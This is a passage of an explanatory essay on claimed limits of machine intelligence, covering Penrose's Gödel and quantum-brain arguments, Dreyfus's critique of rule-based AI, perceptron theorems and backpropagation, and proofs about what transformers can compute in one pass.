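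Other critics pointed out that mathematicians make mistakes. Drew McDermott cited Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem, published in 1879 and not refuted until 1890. Penrose answered that such errors can be corrected, and that his argument concerns an ideal standard of proof that mathematicians approach over time. He also warned that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, most of science would collapse with it.

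This defence weakens his case considerably, because an argument about ideal mathematicians does not automatically apply to real ones. Penrose himself granted that it might seem "not unreasonable" that real mathematicians are computational while the ideal they strive for is not. He then asked how computational beings could come so close to such an ideal. That is a good question, but it is a request for an explanation, not a proof from Gödel's theorem. Science can also progress without every mathematician being sound, as it has despite many false proofs.

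### Non-computable physics

If human thought is not computable and the brain is a physical object, then some physical process in the brain must be non-computable, meaning that no program can reproduce it. Penrose accepts this. According to McCarthy's (1995) summary in *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs*, Penrose holds that nobody can understand natural minds or build artificial ones without new physics.

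Penrose looks for the new physics in a gap in quantum theory. A quantum system can be in a superposition, a combination of several states at once, yet a measurement always finds just one. Physicists disagree about how that one state emerges. Penrose proposes that gravity makes superpositions unstable. A mass in two places at once would involve two different shapes of space-time, and after a certain time only one would remain. He expects the complete theory of this process to be non-computable, but admits that it "has yet to be discovered" and that his reasons for expecting it to be non-computable are far from conclusive. In the most similar existing proposal, the outcome is merely random, which would not give mathematicians any insight.

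With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, Penrose suggested that the process takes place in microtubules, tiny protein tubes in nerve cells and other cells. The superpositions there would have to last long enough to affect what the nerve cells do. Stanley Klein objected that the brain is too warm and its proteins too floppy for this. Penrose agreed that the proposal faced real difficulties, especially in explaining how a quantum state could pass from one nerve cell to the next. When Rick Grush and Patricia Churchland attacked the proposal, Penrose and Hameroff called their arguments highly misleading and in some respects factually wrong.

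The physicist Max Tegmark (2000), in *Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, estimated that superpositions in microtubules would decohere, or lose their quantum character through contact with their surroundings, in about 10^-13 seconds. The brain processes that matter for thought take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second, so the superpositions would be too short-lived by a factor of at least ten billion. Hameroff and two colleagues replied in 2002 that Tegmark had modelled the wrong kind of superposition. They estimated a time between 10^-5 and 10^-4 seconds and argued that conditions inside cells could lengthen it. Even if they are right about the timing, this would only show that quantum effects in the brain are possible, not that any of them are non-computable.

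Penrose thinks there are reasons within physics to want a theory of this kind, and he may be right. But the claim that the brain uses non-computable physics rests mostly on the argument about Gödel's theorem, and is hard to believe without it.

### What kind of limit would follow

If Lucas or Penrose were right, the limit would apply to every digital computer, present or future, whatever its hardware or training. It would also apply to standard quantum computers, which can solve some problems faster but can compute only the functions that a Turing machine can.

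The limit would not apply to every machine in the everyday sense. Penrose holds that the brain is a physical device that does what no Turing machine can, so he rejects the common claim that a computer could simulate any physical system. If so, engineers who understood the relevant physics might build another such device. Lucas also allowed that people might some day create a mind by building something very complicated out of "valves and relays", but he would not call it a machine, because nobody could understand its behaviour as the sum of what its parts do. Complexity alone won't turn a digital computer into such a thing, since a computer follows its program however long the program is.

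### The 2025 theorem on accuracy and trust

A recent theorem uses the same mathematics to reach a more modest conclusion. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, consider systems that either answer a question or abstain. They define three properties:

- A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, although it may abstain as often as it likes.
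- A group of people trusts a system if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate.
- A system has human-level reasoning if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it too.

Their theorem is that no system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once. The simplest version of the proof uses a system A that judges whether programs always stop, and that always responds in a finite time. Someone writes a program that calls A to judge whether the program itself always stops. The program then runs forever if A answers yes, and stops immediately if A answers no or abstains.

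If A answered yes, it would be wrong, so an accurate A does not answer yes. The program therefore stops. People who trust A can conclude from this reasoning that the program stops, but A can never give that answer. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the proof to systems that use randomness or may run forever, and to planning and to finding routes through networks. They also cover systems that give probabilities instead of definite answers, provided the probabilities are never off by more than 0.25.

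Putnam's objection does not affect this theorem, because Panigrahy and Sharan explicitly state what Lucas had to assume. People must assume that A is accurate to know that the program stops, and they call this assumption trust. Because the theorem depends on this assumption, it does not prove that people reason better than machines, and Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that it does.

The definitions are also much stricter than the ordinary meanings of the words. A single wrong answer makes a system inaccurate, so the main theorem does not apply to a system that makes one mistake in a billion. Similarly, a system lacks human-level reasoning if it misses just one of the problems that people can solve. No person would pass that test, since each of us fails at many problems that somebody else has solved. The troublesome program is specific to A, and a different system might judge it correctly.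 The theorem therefore leaves open whether a computer could do intellectual work about as well as people do.

### The record in mathematics

Computers have recently become much better at mathematics, the subject Lucas and Penrose wrote about. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reports that the best system scored about 5 percent when Tier 4 came out in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI had found errors in many of the original 50 problems and replaced them with a corrected set of 43. But the corrections can hardly explain most of such a large rise.

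Benchmark problems have known answers, so they do not test original research. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI (2026) released 722 manuscripts by a model that it has not made public. Many include proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, but a reader still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026) reports OpenAI's warning that results without a formal proof could contain errors. It is too early to say how many of these will turn out to be correct.

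None of this refutes Lucas, and no number of further successes would. He claimed that each consistent machine cannot prove a sentence constructed specially for it, not that some difficult theorem is beyond all computers. He expected machines to outdo people at much of mathematics, and he always allowed that they could produce proofs in a formal system, which is what a Lean proof is. Refuting his argument requires showing that a premise is false or unsupported, as Putnam did.

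The results suggest that the sentence a machine cannot prove has very little to do with mathematical ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the standard axioms of set theory are more than enough for all ordinary mathematics. A machine confined to those axioms could in principle prove almost everything that mathematicians publish, though it would still have a Gödel sentence it could not prove. Lucas called the question on which machines fail "niggling" and even trivial. He needed to show only one difference between minds and machines, but one difference does not prevent a machine from doing mathematics as well as people.

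This evidence counts more against Penrose, because he also made claims about ability. He expected that sufficiently sensitive questioning would usually expose a computer that lacked genuine understanding. He also saw no good reason to think that a procedure that builds abilities from the bottom up, as training does, would lead to an algorithm that matches human mathematical insight. Present systems make mistakes, so they are not the perfectly sound algorithm he had in mind. But their training was roughly this kind of procedure, and it has taken them much further in mathematics than his argument suggests it would.

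## Hubert Dreyfus on what computers can't do

Unlike Lucas and Penrose, who argued from a theorem, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who taught at MIT and later at Berkeley, started from things people do every day without effort, such as following a remark or seeing which part of a chessboard matters. He argued that digital computers can only apply rules to separate facts, and that people do these things in some other way.

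### Rule-based programs and the forecasts made for them

The programs that Dreyfus attacked manipulated symbols by explicit rules. A programmer decided what each symbol stood for and wrote rules for turning one expression into another. In the 1950s Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the Logic Theorist, which proved 38 of 52 theorems from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. Trying every combination of steps would have taken far too long, so they gave the program heuristics, rules of thumb that often help but don't guarantee a solution. Their next program, the General Problem Solver, compared its current state with the goal, applied an operation that reduced the difference, and repeated this until it reached the goal. It could solve the puzzle of getting three missionaries and three cannibals across a river without the cannibals outnumbering the missionaries on either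 bank.

In 1957 Simon said there were already machines "that think, that learn and that create". He predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. Marvin Minsky of MIT later wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

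In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) compared such forecasts with the results. He wrote the paper for the RAND Corporation, the research institute where Newell and Simon had done much of their early work. In game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, he found early success followed by unexpected difficulty. One reviewer had praised a geometry program for finding a proof that the greatest mathematicians of 2,000 years had missed. Dreyfus pointed out that Pappus had published it in about AD 300. He compared the researchers to alchemists, who had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then tried for centuries to make gold without success.

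By the time Dreyfus expanded the paper into a book, *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Simon's ten years had passed. No computer was close to winning the chess championship, and Newell had given up the General Problem Solver, which quickly ran out of memory on anything but modest problems. In a 1968 book about programs from earlier in the decade, Minsky conceded that the programs worked best when given exactly the facts they needed and bogged down as more were added.

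Missed deadlines show that the forecasts were wrong, but not that the goal can't be reached. Dreyfus therefore asked why the researchers remained confident, and concluded that they were relying on assumptions they had never tested.

### The four assumptions

Dreyfus identified four:

- The biological assumption is that the brain, at some level, processes information in separate steps, using something like on/off switches.
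- The psychological assumption is that the mind applies formal rules to bits of information.
- The epistemological assumption is that formal rules can express everything people know, whether or not people follow those rules themselves.
- The ontological assumption is that the world consists of facts that are independent of one another and of any situation.

Dreyfus challenged the biological assumption by citing evidence that nerve cells do not work simply as switches. A cell either fires or does not, but if the information lies in how fast it fires, the brain uses a continuous quantity, like an analogue device. This is a reasonable point about brains, but it is a weak argument against computers because a digital computer can represent a firing rate as a number, as precisely as needed.

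Dreyfus's best evidence against the psychological assumption came from Newell and Simon's own experiments, in which people thought aloud while solving problems. One chess player began by noticing that an opposing rook was undefended, then worked through possible moves. Dreyfus called the first step "zeroing in" and the second "counting out". Newell and Simon assumed that the player had found the rook by a rapid unconscious search. Dreyfus asked why, if this search was so quick and accurate, the player then switched to a slow and clumsy conscious one. He suggested that the player was dimly aware of the whole board, and that this awareness made one area look promising.

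Dreyfus also distinguished describing a process with rules from following rules. When a chemical solution settles into equilibrium, a computer can calculate the outcome by solving equations step by step, but the solution does not go through those steps. In the same way, rules that predicted everything a person did would not show that the person was following them, though Newell and Simon were inclined to infer this. A computer could still get the same result by its own steps, so Dreyfus also needed his arguments against the other two assumptions.

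### Why a longer list of facts would not help

Bar-Hillel had said that nobody could write down everything a reader knows. Dreyfus went further and argued that no list of facts, however long, would be enough, because a fact's meaning and importance depend on the situation.

Dreyfus's example in his 1972 book is a knife, which means different things at dinner, in an operating theatre and in a fight. A program that starts from separate facts has to identify the context before it can interpret the knife. But it can identify the context only from other facts, and it needs a broader context to determine which of those are relevant. At a party, for example, what people are wearing is usually relevant and the number of insects in the room is not. The broadest context is human life in general, and the programmer would have to spell out what everybody takes for granted in living it.

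According to Dreyfus, people avoid this regress because they are always already in a situation. They carry over a sense of what matters from the moment before and adjust it as things change. What matters depends on their needs and on what their bodies can do, and neither comes as a list. People often feel only a vague dissatisfaction and find out what they wanted when something relieves it. They learn many skills from examples and practise them without consulting rules. Dreyfus took much of this from the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who had described how people engage with the world through practical activity before they form any theory of it.

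The regress is a real problem for a program that must interpret facts one at a time by rules chosen in advance. But Dreyfus sometimes asked more of computers than people can do. His 1965 paper uses the example of a gambler betting on horses, who usually considers a horse's age, jockey and past performance. A particular race might instead depend on the horse's allergy to goldenrod or the jockey's quarrel with the owner. A program cannot examine every such possibility, and if it rules some out beforehand, it will sometimes miss the one that matters, as nearly every gambler will. To match people, a program needs to judge relevance about as well as they do, which does not require access to an infinite number of facts.

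### Digital computers or rule-based programs?

Dreyfus was inconsistent about how much he ruled out. The summary of his 1965 paper states that significant progress on the harder kinds of intelligent activity must await "computers of an entirely different sort", and the conclusion calls for "non-digital automata". These statements seem to set a limit on all digital computers. Yet in the middle of the paper he accepts that the brain is a physical system, that equations can describe any physical system, and that a digital computer could therefore simulate a brain in principle. He dismisses the possibility because nobody knows the equations, and solving them for even the simplest reaction would take prohibitively long. These are limits of knowledge and computing power, so they rule out the simulation only in practice.

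Dreyfus's claims in the 1972 book vary in strength. At one point he says that a machine limited to passing through a series of definite states cannot simulate indefinite human needs. This would rule out every digital computer, but the argument is weak. A weather program also passes through definite states, and it simulates winds and clouds that have no sharp edges. If a computer could in principle simulate a whole brain, as Dreyfus had granted in 1965, it could simulate whatever in the brain gives rise to indefinite needs.

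Elsewhere Dreyfus calls the human way of being in a situation "unprogrammable in principle using presently conceivable techniques". The claim that the limit holds in principle conflicts with the qualifier "presently conceivable", which ties it to a particular time. If the limit belongs to the techniques of 1972, other techniques might remove it.

Dreyfus was most cautious in his claims about learning. He considered whether a computer could start with a few fixed responses, as a baby does, and learn to be intelligent, which is close to what Turing had proposed. He replied that the psychology and computer techniques of the time could not settle this question, and that he had argued only against attempts to program adult intelligence directly. He still had doubts, because he saw no reason to think that anything without human bodily capacities could gain access to a world organised around those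 capacities.

The book also mentions the perceptron, an early kind of neural network. Dreyfus noted that a digital computer could simulate such a network, and that such a program would not be a heuristic program in Simon's sense. His arguments against rules therefore did not automatically apply to it. He also had no doubt that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours, with sense organs and a body, would be intelligent.

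Dreyfus's texts of 1965 and 1972 support quite well the claim that present methods are limited and, less certainly, the claim that digital computers in general are limited in practice. He also claims a limit in principle, but this conflicts with what he conceded about simulating the brain.

### Papert's reply

Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked with Minsky at MIT, answered Dreyfus with a long and angry memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968). He accused Dreyfus of getting nearly all his facts wrong and of knowing too little about programming to judge what was difficult. He complained that Dreyfus took technical problems that Simon and Newell had reported in particular programs and declared them obstacles for all possible programs. According to Papert, Dreyfus concluded that no algorithm could do something when he could not imagine how one might.

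Papert also distrusted the appeal to experience. He wrote that how thinking feels tells us little about the mechanisms of the brain and even less about how a machine must work to get the same result. A clear blue sky looks continuous, though the retina that registers it is a mosaic of separate cells. This is a fair answer to any argument that uses how chess feels to show what a chess program must do. It is less effective against the regress of contexts, because that argument is about how a program could pick out relevant facts, not about how anything feels.

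The objection to Dreyfus that has held up best concerns the size of computers. Papert pointed out that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade, without asking what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do. Papert joked that Dreyfus's theory of computation took account of no number "between 'twenty' and 'enormous'". A single chip for training neural networks now performs more than a hundred million times as many operations per second as the fastest computer of 1965. Methods that were hopeless then because they needed too much computation are now routine.

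Papert was less successful in defending the research itself. He denied that it was stagnating and compared it to aviation, where specialists working on small technical problems had replaced inventors who built whole aeroplanes. But those specialists improved the same general kind of aeroplane. By contrast, the systems that now converse and translate well mostly grew out of the study of learning networks, which Papert and Minsky did much to discourage with their proofs about simple perceptrons.

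### What Dreyfus claimed about chess

In 1965, Dreyfus was correct to write that no chess program could yet play even amateur chess. The best-known program had lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 1960. In 1967, Dreyfus lost to MacHack, a program Richard Greenblatt wrote at MIT. Papert enjoyed the result, and people often remember Dreyfus as having said that computers would never play good chess. Dreyfus complained that his critics had misquoted him, and he explained in a note to the 1972 book that he had described only the programs of the time.

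He was right about that sentence, but he had said more about chess. In the 1965 paper Dreyfus accepted that a computer could in principle calculate every possible game. But because the number of positions grows exponentially with each move ahead, real programs had to use heuristics to discard most branches, and in some games they would always discard the winning line. He also argued that a program could not properly define a concept like "danger" without circularity, since whether a piece is in danger depends on the rest of the position, including whether other pieces are in danger. At that point, he wrote, the limits of heuristic chess programs would become a matter of principle. In 1972 he reported that MacHack had stopped improving and said this was to be expected given the limitations of digital computers.

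Dreyfus didn't say that computers would never play chess well, but he gave reasons to expect them to stall at a low level, and they didn't. In 1997, 30 years after Simon's deadline, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. It examined about 200 million positions a second, whereas Newell, Shaw and Simon had estimated that a human player considers fewer than 100 before choosing a move. Deep Blue won by counting out on an enormous scale, which is evidence against Dreyfus's expectations about machines but not against his account of how humans play.

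AlphaZero, a later program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, is more of a problem for Dreyfus. In 1972 he thought that chess programs needed something like the master's way of seeing a board as having promising and threatening areas, but he found it hard to say what this could be in a computer, which calculates in discrete steps. AlphaZero combines a search with a neural network that it trains by playing against itself. The network takes in the whole position and, without having been given a definition of danger, estimates which moves deserve attention and who is likely to win. With its help, AlphaZero beat the leading conventional program while examining roughly a thousandth as many positions per second. Whether or not the network resembles human perception, it zeroes in on the moves that matter, and it runs on digital hardware.

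### The later editions and neural networks

The second edition of the book appeared in 1979, with a new introduction about programs that worked in small artificial worlds. The best known was Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, which could discuss and rearrange simulated toy blocks. Dreyfus denied that researchers could build up to everyday understanding by adding one small world to another. Buying and selling, for example, makes sense only to someone who already knows a great deal about people and what they want.

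The third edition, published in 1992, was titled *What Computers Still Can't Do*. The word "still" implies that the limits had held for the twenty years since the first edition, but leaves open whether they would last. By then Dreyfus regarded rule-based artificial intelligence as a failed research programme, so his view of its rival was of more interest. He and his brother Stuart, an engineer at Berkeley, had already described the split between the two. In their account, one school took problem solving as its model of intelligence and used logic, while the other took learning as its model, used statistics and tried to simulate the interactions of neurons.

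Dreyfus welcomed neural networks as evidence that a system could behave intelligently without a theory of its surroundings. But he worried that, because any set of examples is compatible with many generalisations, a network might pick one that no person would find sensible. To generalise as people do, he argued, it might have to share human needs and emotions and have a body much like ours, which he thought was a very distant prospect. His objection had shifted from symbols, rules and digital states to what a network would have to learn from, so it depends partly on what kinds of training turn out to be enough.

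### Common sense and the Winograd schemas

Common sense is a good test of the whole dispute, since both the regress of contexts and the worry about generalisation concern the ability to tell what is relevant. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge. It uses pairs of sentences like Davis's about the trophy and the suitcase, and its name comes from an example that Winograd had published in 1972:

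- The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence.
- The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they advocated violence.

In the first sentence "they" means the councilmen and in the second it means the demonstrators. To tell which, a reader has to know something about why councils refuse permits.

Levesque and his colleagues thought that a machine that reliably answered such questions would very probably be thinking. At first the test looked as hard as they had hoped. In a 2016 contest, the best program got 58 percent right, not much better than guessing. In 2019 OpenAI's language model GPT-2 scored about 71 percent on a standard set of 273 questions. Researchers simply replaced the pronoun with each noun in turn and counted the version to which the model gave the higher probability as its answer. Later that year a network with extra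 training on similar questions reached about 90 percent, close to the human level.

Researchers then disagreed about what the scores meant. Some questions were easier than they looked because one noun appears with the key word more often in ordinary text. The questions were also on the internet, so they could have been in a model's training data. Scores fell noticeably when researchers gave credit only for answering both sentences of a pair correctly. To reduce such shortcuts, another group collected about 44,000 new problems, called WinoGrande, and filtered out many that simple word associations could solve. People scored 94 percent on these, and the best system at first scored 79 percent. In 2023 OpenAI reported 87.5 percent for GPT-4. Several of the people behind the original challenge, including Levesque's co-author Ernest Davis, concluded that machines had beaten the test without acquiring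 human common sense.

Their conclusion seems right, but it is easy to take too much comfort from it. Although shortcuts explain some of the early success, they are a less convincing explanation of high scores on new problems that researchers had chosen to exclude them. At the least, a network can learn from text a great many facts that nobody typed in and apply the relevant one to a sentence, which Dreyfus gave reasons to think a digital computer could not do. But each Winograd schema offers two answers and describes the situation in a line or two, so the schemas hardly test his main concern, which was finding one's way in situations that nobody has described in advance.

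Neural networks succeeded where rules had failed, which largely proves Dreyfus right about the methods of the 1960s. He also anticipated the objection that a network is itself a program whose every step follows a rule of arithmetic. He distinguished rules at the level of physics, which he allowed, from rules for handling information about the world, and a network's multiplications are not rules of the second kind. But this answer also removes his reason for doubting digital computers. If the lowest level of a system can follow rules while its behaviour as a whole does not come from rules about the world, then being digital is no obstacle to the kind of flexibility he described.

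### Whether intelligence needs a body

Dreyfus's remaining argument is about the body, and it doesn't depend on how a machine computes. If people know what matters because they get hungry, tired and hurt, a system that never does may lack the basis for the same judgements. Language models have no bodily needs, and they learn mostly from text and images that people have made.

In the 1980s Douglas Lenat, who was trying to build the kind of hand-written encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel had dismissed, argued that common sense does not require much of a body. His counterexample to Dreyfus was Madeleine, a woman described by the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She was blind from birth, had never used her hands, and had learned most of what she knew from books that others read to her. Dreyfus replied in the 1992 edition that Madeleine still had feelings, and a body with an inside and an outside that other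 people could move around. The reply is fair, but it greatly weakens the requirement. If a body like Madeleine's is enough, common sense does not require skilled movement, and it becomes harder to say which part of having a body is essential.

Language models are a more extreme case than Madeleine, because they have no body. Their ability to answer questions about hunger, pain and heavy boxes suggests that people have put much of what they learn through their bodies into words. A defender of Dreyfus can answer that the models rely on other people's experience and will make mistakes where nobody has written down what matters. That would not rule out human-level intelligence in a digital computer, since engineers can connect one to sensors and limbs and let it learn from what happens. Whether it would need sensors and limbs depends partly on whether the definition of intelligence includes physical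 tasks. For purely mental work, the argument implies that systems trained on records of human life will keep misjudging what is relevant in unfamiliar situations, however many records they are given, and that experience of their own would help.

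## Perceptrons and transformers as proofs about one design

Papert accused Dreyfus of treating the problems of particular programs as obstacles for all possible programs. A year later, in 1969, Papert and Minsky published a book of theorems about the perceptron, a simple neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had introduced in 1957. The theorems are correct, but many readers made much the same mistake by taking them as a limit on neural networks in general.

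### What a single-layer perceptron cannot compute

A single-layer perceptron makes yes-or-no decisions by weighing evidence. It takes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs 1 if the sum is above a threshold θ and 0 otherwise. If there are two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of them 0 or 1, it outputs 1 exactly when

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ.

Exclusive-or is the function that is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. To compute it, the weights and the threshold would have to satisfy four inequalities, one for each possible input:

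- Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so 0 ≤ θ.
- Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so w₁ > θ.
- Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so w₂ > θ.
- Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ.

Adding the two middle inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least as large as θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ. This contradicts the last inequality, so no such weights exist, and more training or a faster computer would not help.

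A second layer solves the problem. Let one hidden unit, h₁, output 1 if x₁ + x₂ > 0.5, and let another, h₂, output 1 if x₁ + x₂ > 1.5. The output unit then gives 1 if h₁ − h₂ > 0.5.

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ (at least one) | h₂ (both) | h₁ − h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

### What Minsky and Papert proved

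In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) studied a more powerful machine than this. Their perceptron applies a set of small tests to a picture made of points, then takes a weighted sum of the results. Each test may use several points at once, and the order of a perceptron is the largest number of points that any one test uses. A perceptron of order two can compute exclusive-or, because it can include the test "both inputs are 1" and give it a weight of −2. The important question is how the order has to grow as the problem gets bigger.

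Parity extends exclusive-or to n inputs and is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can compute parity only if at least one of its tests examines all n inputs. The proof averages the weighted sum over every rearrangement of the inputs. Rearranging them does not change the parity, so the average stays on the correct side of the threshold. The average depends only on m, the number of inputs that are 1. If no test examines more than k inputs, the average is a polynomial in m of degree at most k. As m goes from 0 to n, the correct answer switches n times, so the polynomial must cross the threshold n times. A polynomial of degree k can cross a given level at most k times, so k is at least n. A test that examines all the inputs could compute parity by itself, so the rest of the perceptron would be unnecessary.

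Connectedness is the question of whether all the parts of a figure are joined together. Suppose each test covers only a small region of a figure with three long parallel lines. At each end, a short stroke joins the middle line to either the top line or the bottom one. If both strokes go to the top line, the bottom line is loose and the figure is disconnected. Moving either stroke down on its own connects everything, so each of these changes must raise the sum above the threshold. No test covers both ends, so moving both strokes adds the two increases, and the perceptron still classifies the figure as connected even though the top line is now loose. This is exclusive-or again, because the figure is connected only when the strokes at the two ends go in different directions.

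Tests that examine scattered points do not help much. For a grid of 100 by 100 points, Minsky and Papert found that a perceptron that detects whether a figure is connected needs tests that each cover many hundreds of points. An ordinary program can start at one black point, mark its neighbours, then mark theirs, and so on, and finally check whether any black point remains unmarked. It uses each result to decide what to do next, whereas a perceptron runs all its tests independently. Minsky and Papert were mainly interested in this contrast between serial and parallel computation, and chose the perceptron as a simple parallel machine to study.

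### How people read the book

Minsky and Papert knew that perceptrons could be stacked, and they defined a machine whose tests are themselves simple perceptrons, like the two-layer network above. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had shown in 1943 that networks of threshold units can compute any logical function. But nobody had a good way to train the inner layers. In the book's last chapter, Minsky and Papert gave their "intuitive judgment" that the extension to many layers would be sterile, and said that confirming or rejecting this was an important research problem. They presented it as a conjecture, but it gained some authority from coming at the end of a book of theorems.

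Papert (1988) later wrote that people had read *Perceptrons* as proof that the neural network approach was dead, when it had shown much less. He also conceded that some of what the book suggested was misleading.

According to the university course text *Chapter 9*, the main American funder of AI research then moved almost entirely to symbolic methods, though the downturn in neural networks had several causes. One cause predated the book. Minsky and Papert estimated that as many as a hundred groups had experimented with such machines, which did well on very simple problems but rapidly got worse on harder ones. The sociologist Olazaran (1993) describes the training of multilayer networks as a "reverse salient", a lagging part that holds back the rest of a technology.

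### What backpropagation changed

A threshold unit jumps from 0 to 1, so a tiny change in a weight usually has no effect on the output and gives no hint about which way to adjust it. Backpropagation needs units whose response has a usable slope. Early networks trained this way used a smooth S-shaped response, s, while many present ones use a function that is zero for negative sums and rises in a straight line for positive ones. Take the simplest possible case, with one input x, one hidden unit h = s(vx), one output y = s(wh), a correct answer t and an error E = ½(y − t)². The chain rule of calculus shows how fast the error changes with each weight:

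- for the output weight w, the rate is (y − t) · s′(wh) · h;
- for the hidden weight v, it is (y − t) · s′(wh) · w · s′(vx) · x.

The first two factors are the same in both lines, so a computer can calculate them once at the output and pass them back through the network, however many layers there are. The sign of each rate shows which way to shift the weight.

Several people had found versions of this method earlier, but David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986. They showed that hidden units could learn useful features that nobody had designed, and their examples included exclusive-or and parity. These results didn't contradict any theorem in *Perceptrons*, since the new networks were a different design, but they weakened the book's conjecture that many layers would be sterile.

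A theorem guarantees that training a single-layer perceptron eventually finds correct weights if any exist. Minsky and Papert pointed out that this means little on its own, since trying every setting in turn would also succeed eventually. Backpropagation has no such guarantee for networks with hidden layers and can get stuck at weights that are better only than similar weights. In practice, though, it has worked well on very large networks.

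### The universal approximation theorem

In 1989 George Cybenko proved that a single hidden layer is enough to approximate a very wide range of functions, and Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved a similar result independently. Let f be any continuous function on a bounded region, such as all lists of ten numbers between 0 and 1, and choose any margin of error ε, however small. Then there is some number of hidden units N, and some choice of weights, for which

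F(x) = a₁s(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_N s(w_N·x + b_N)

differs from f(x) by less than ε everywhere in the region. With one input, it is easy to see why. A steep S-curve is almost a step, the difference between two steps is a bump, and enough narrow bumps of the right heights can trace any continuous curve.

This theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist. N may be impossibly large, training may not find the weights, a limited set of examples may not be enough to identify f, and the network may not behave sensibly outside the region. People sometimes mistakenly cite the theorem as proof that a neural network can learn anything, which is the opposite of the mistake they made about perceptrons. Some critics argue that finding the weights for human-level intelligence is intractable, which would be consistent with Cybenko's proof.

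### Transformers that answer in one pass

Nearly all current large language models are transformers, a design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each as a list of numbers. In each layer, an operation called attention gives every position a weighted average of information from earlier positions, and a small network then transforms the result. Each layer processes all positions at the same time. Engineers fix the number of layers when they build the model, so a text of 100,000 tokens passes through the same number of layers as a text of ten.

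*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved a limit on what a transformer can compute in one pass. If the number of digits in each of the model's internal numbers grows only as the logarithm of the text's length, the transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve using the same number of layers for every input length and a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least k of its inputs are 1, so it is a perceptron with equal weights. Roughly, enough processors working in parallel could solve these problems in a fixed number of steps.

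Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain the proof in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. A few layers of threshold gates can compute the averages and other arithmetic in one transformer layer, so a fixed number of transformer layers gives a circuit of fixed depth. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extended the result to far higher precision than any practical system uses, so greater precision would not remove the limit.

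### Tracking a sequence of swaps

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, illustrate the limit with a list of instructions to swap balls, followed by a question about where one ball ends up. Suppose balls A to E lie in positions 1 to 5:

- At the start, the order is A B C D E.
- Swapping positions 1 and 3 gives C B A D E.
- Swapping positions 3 and 5 gives C B E D A.
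- Swapping positions 2 and 4 gives C D E B A.

Ball A is now in position 5. Each step is trivial, but it depends on the one before. The same structure appears in more useful tasks, such as tracking the pieces in a chess game or the variables in a computer program.

Some tasks of this kind have a parallel shortcut. To find out whether a light is on after a thousand instructions, you can count the ones that flip the switch and check whether the total is odd. This problem is called parity. A one-layer perceptron can't compute it without a test that examines every input, but a circuit with a few layers of threshold gates computes it easily. Nobody knows a fixed-depth shortcut for tracking the five balls, which is among the hardest problems in NC¹, a class that contains TC⁰. If the two classes are different, as most experts believe, no transformer that answers in one pass can track the balls through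 sequences of every length.

That "if" distinguishes this result from the perceptron proof, because nobody has shown that the two classes differ. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that nobody even knows whether TC⁰ contains every problem a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that their limits apply only to long enough inputs, and a practical model might never receive an input that long. A model could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, so a thousand swaps would take ten rounds and a million would take twenty. If each round needs only a few layers, a model with a hundred layers could in principle track any sequence that fits into its input.

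One unconditional result covers transformers with several layers, but it is even further from practice. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes a theorem by Chen, Peng and Wu about applying functions one after another. A transformer with L layers cannot do this for L functions if H × d × p is at most n^(2^(−4L)), where H is the number of attention heads (parallel attention operations), d is their size, p is the precision in bits and n is the input length. With 64 heads of size 128 and 16-bit numbers, the product is 131,072. Even for a single layer, the theorem would then apply only if n were at least about 10^82, which is more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe.

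### What written steps add

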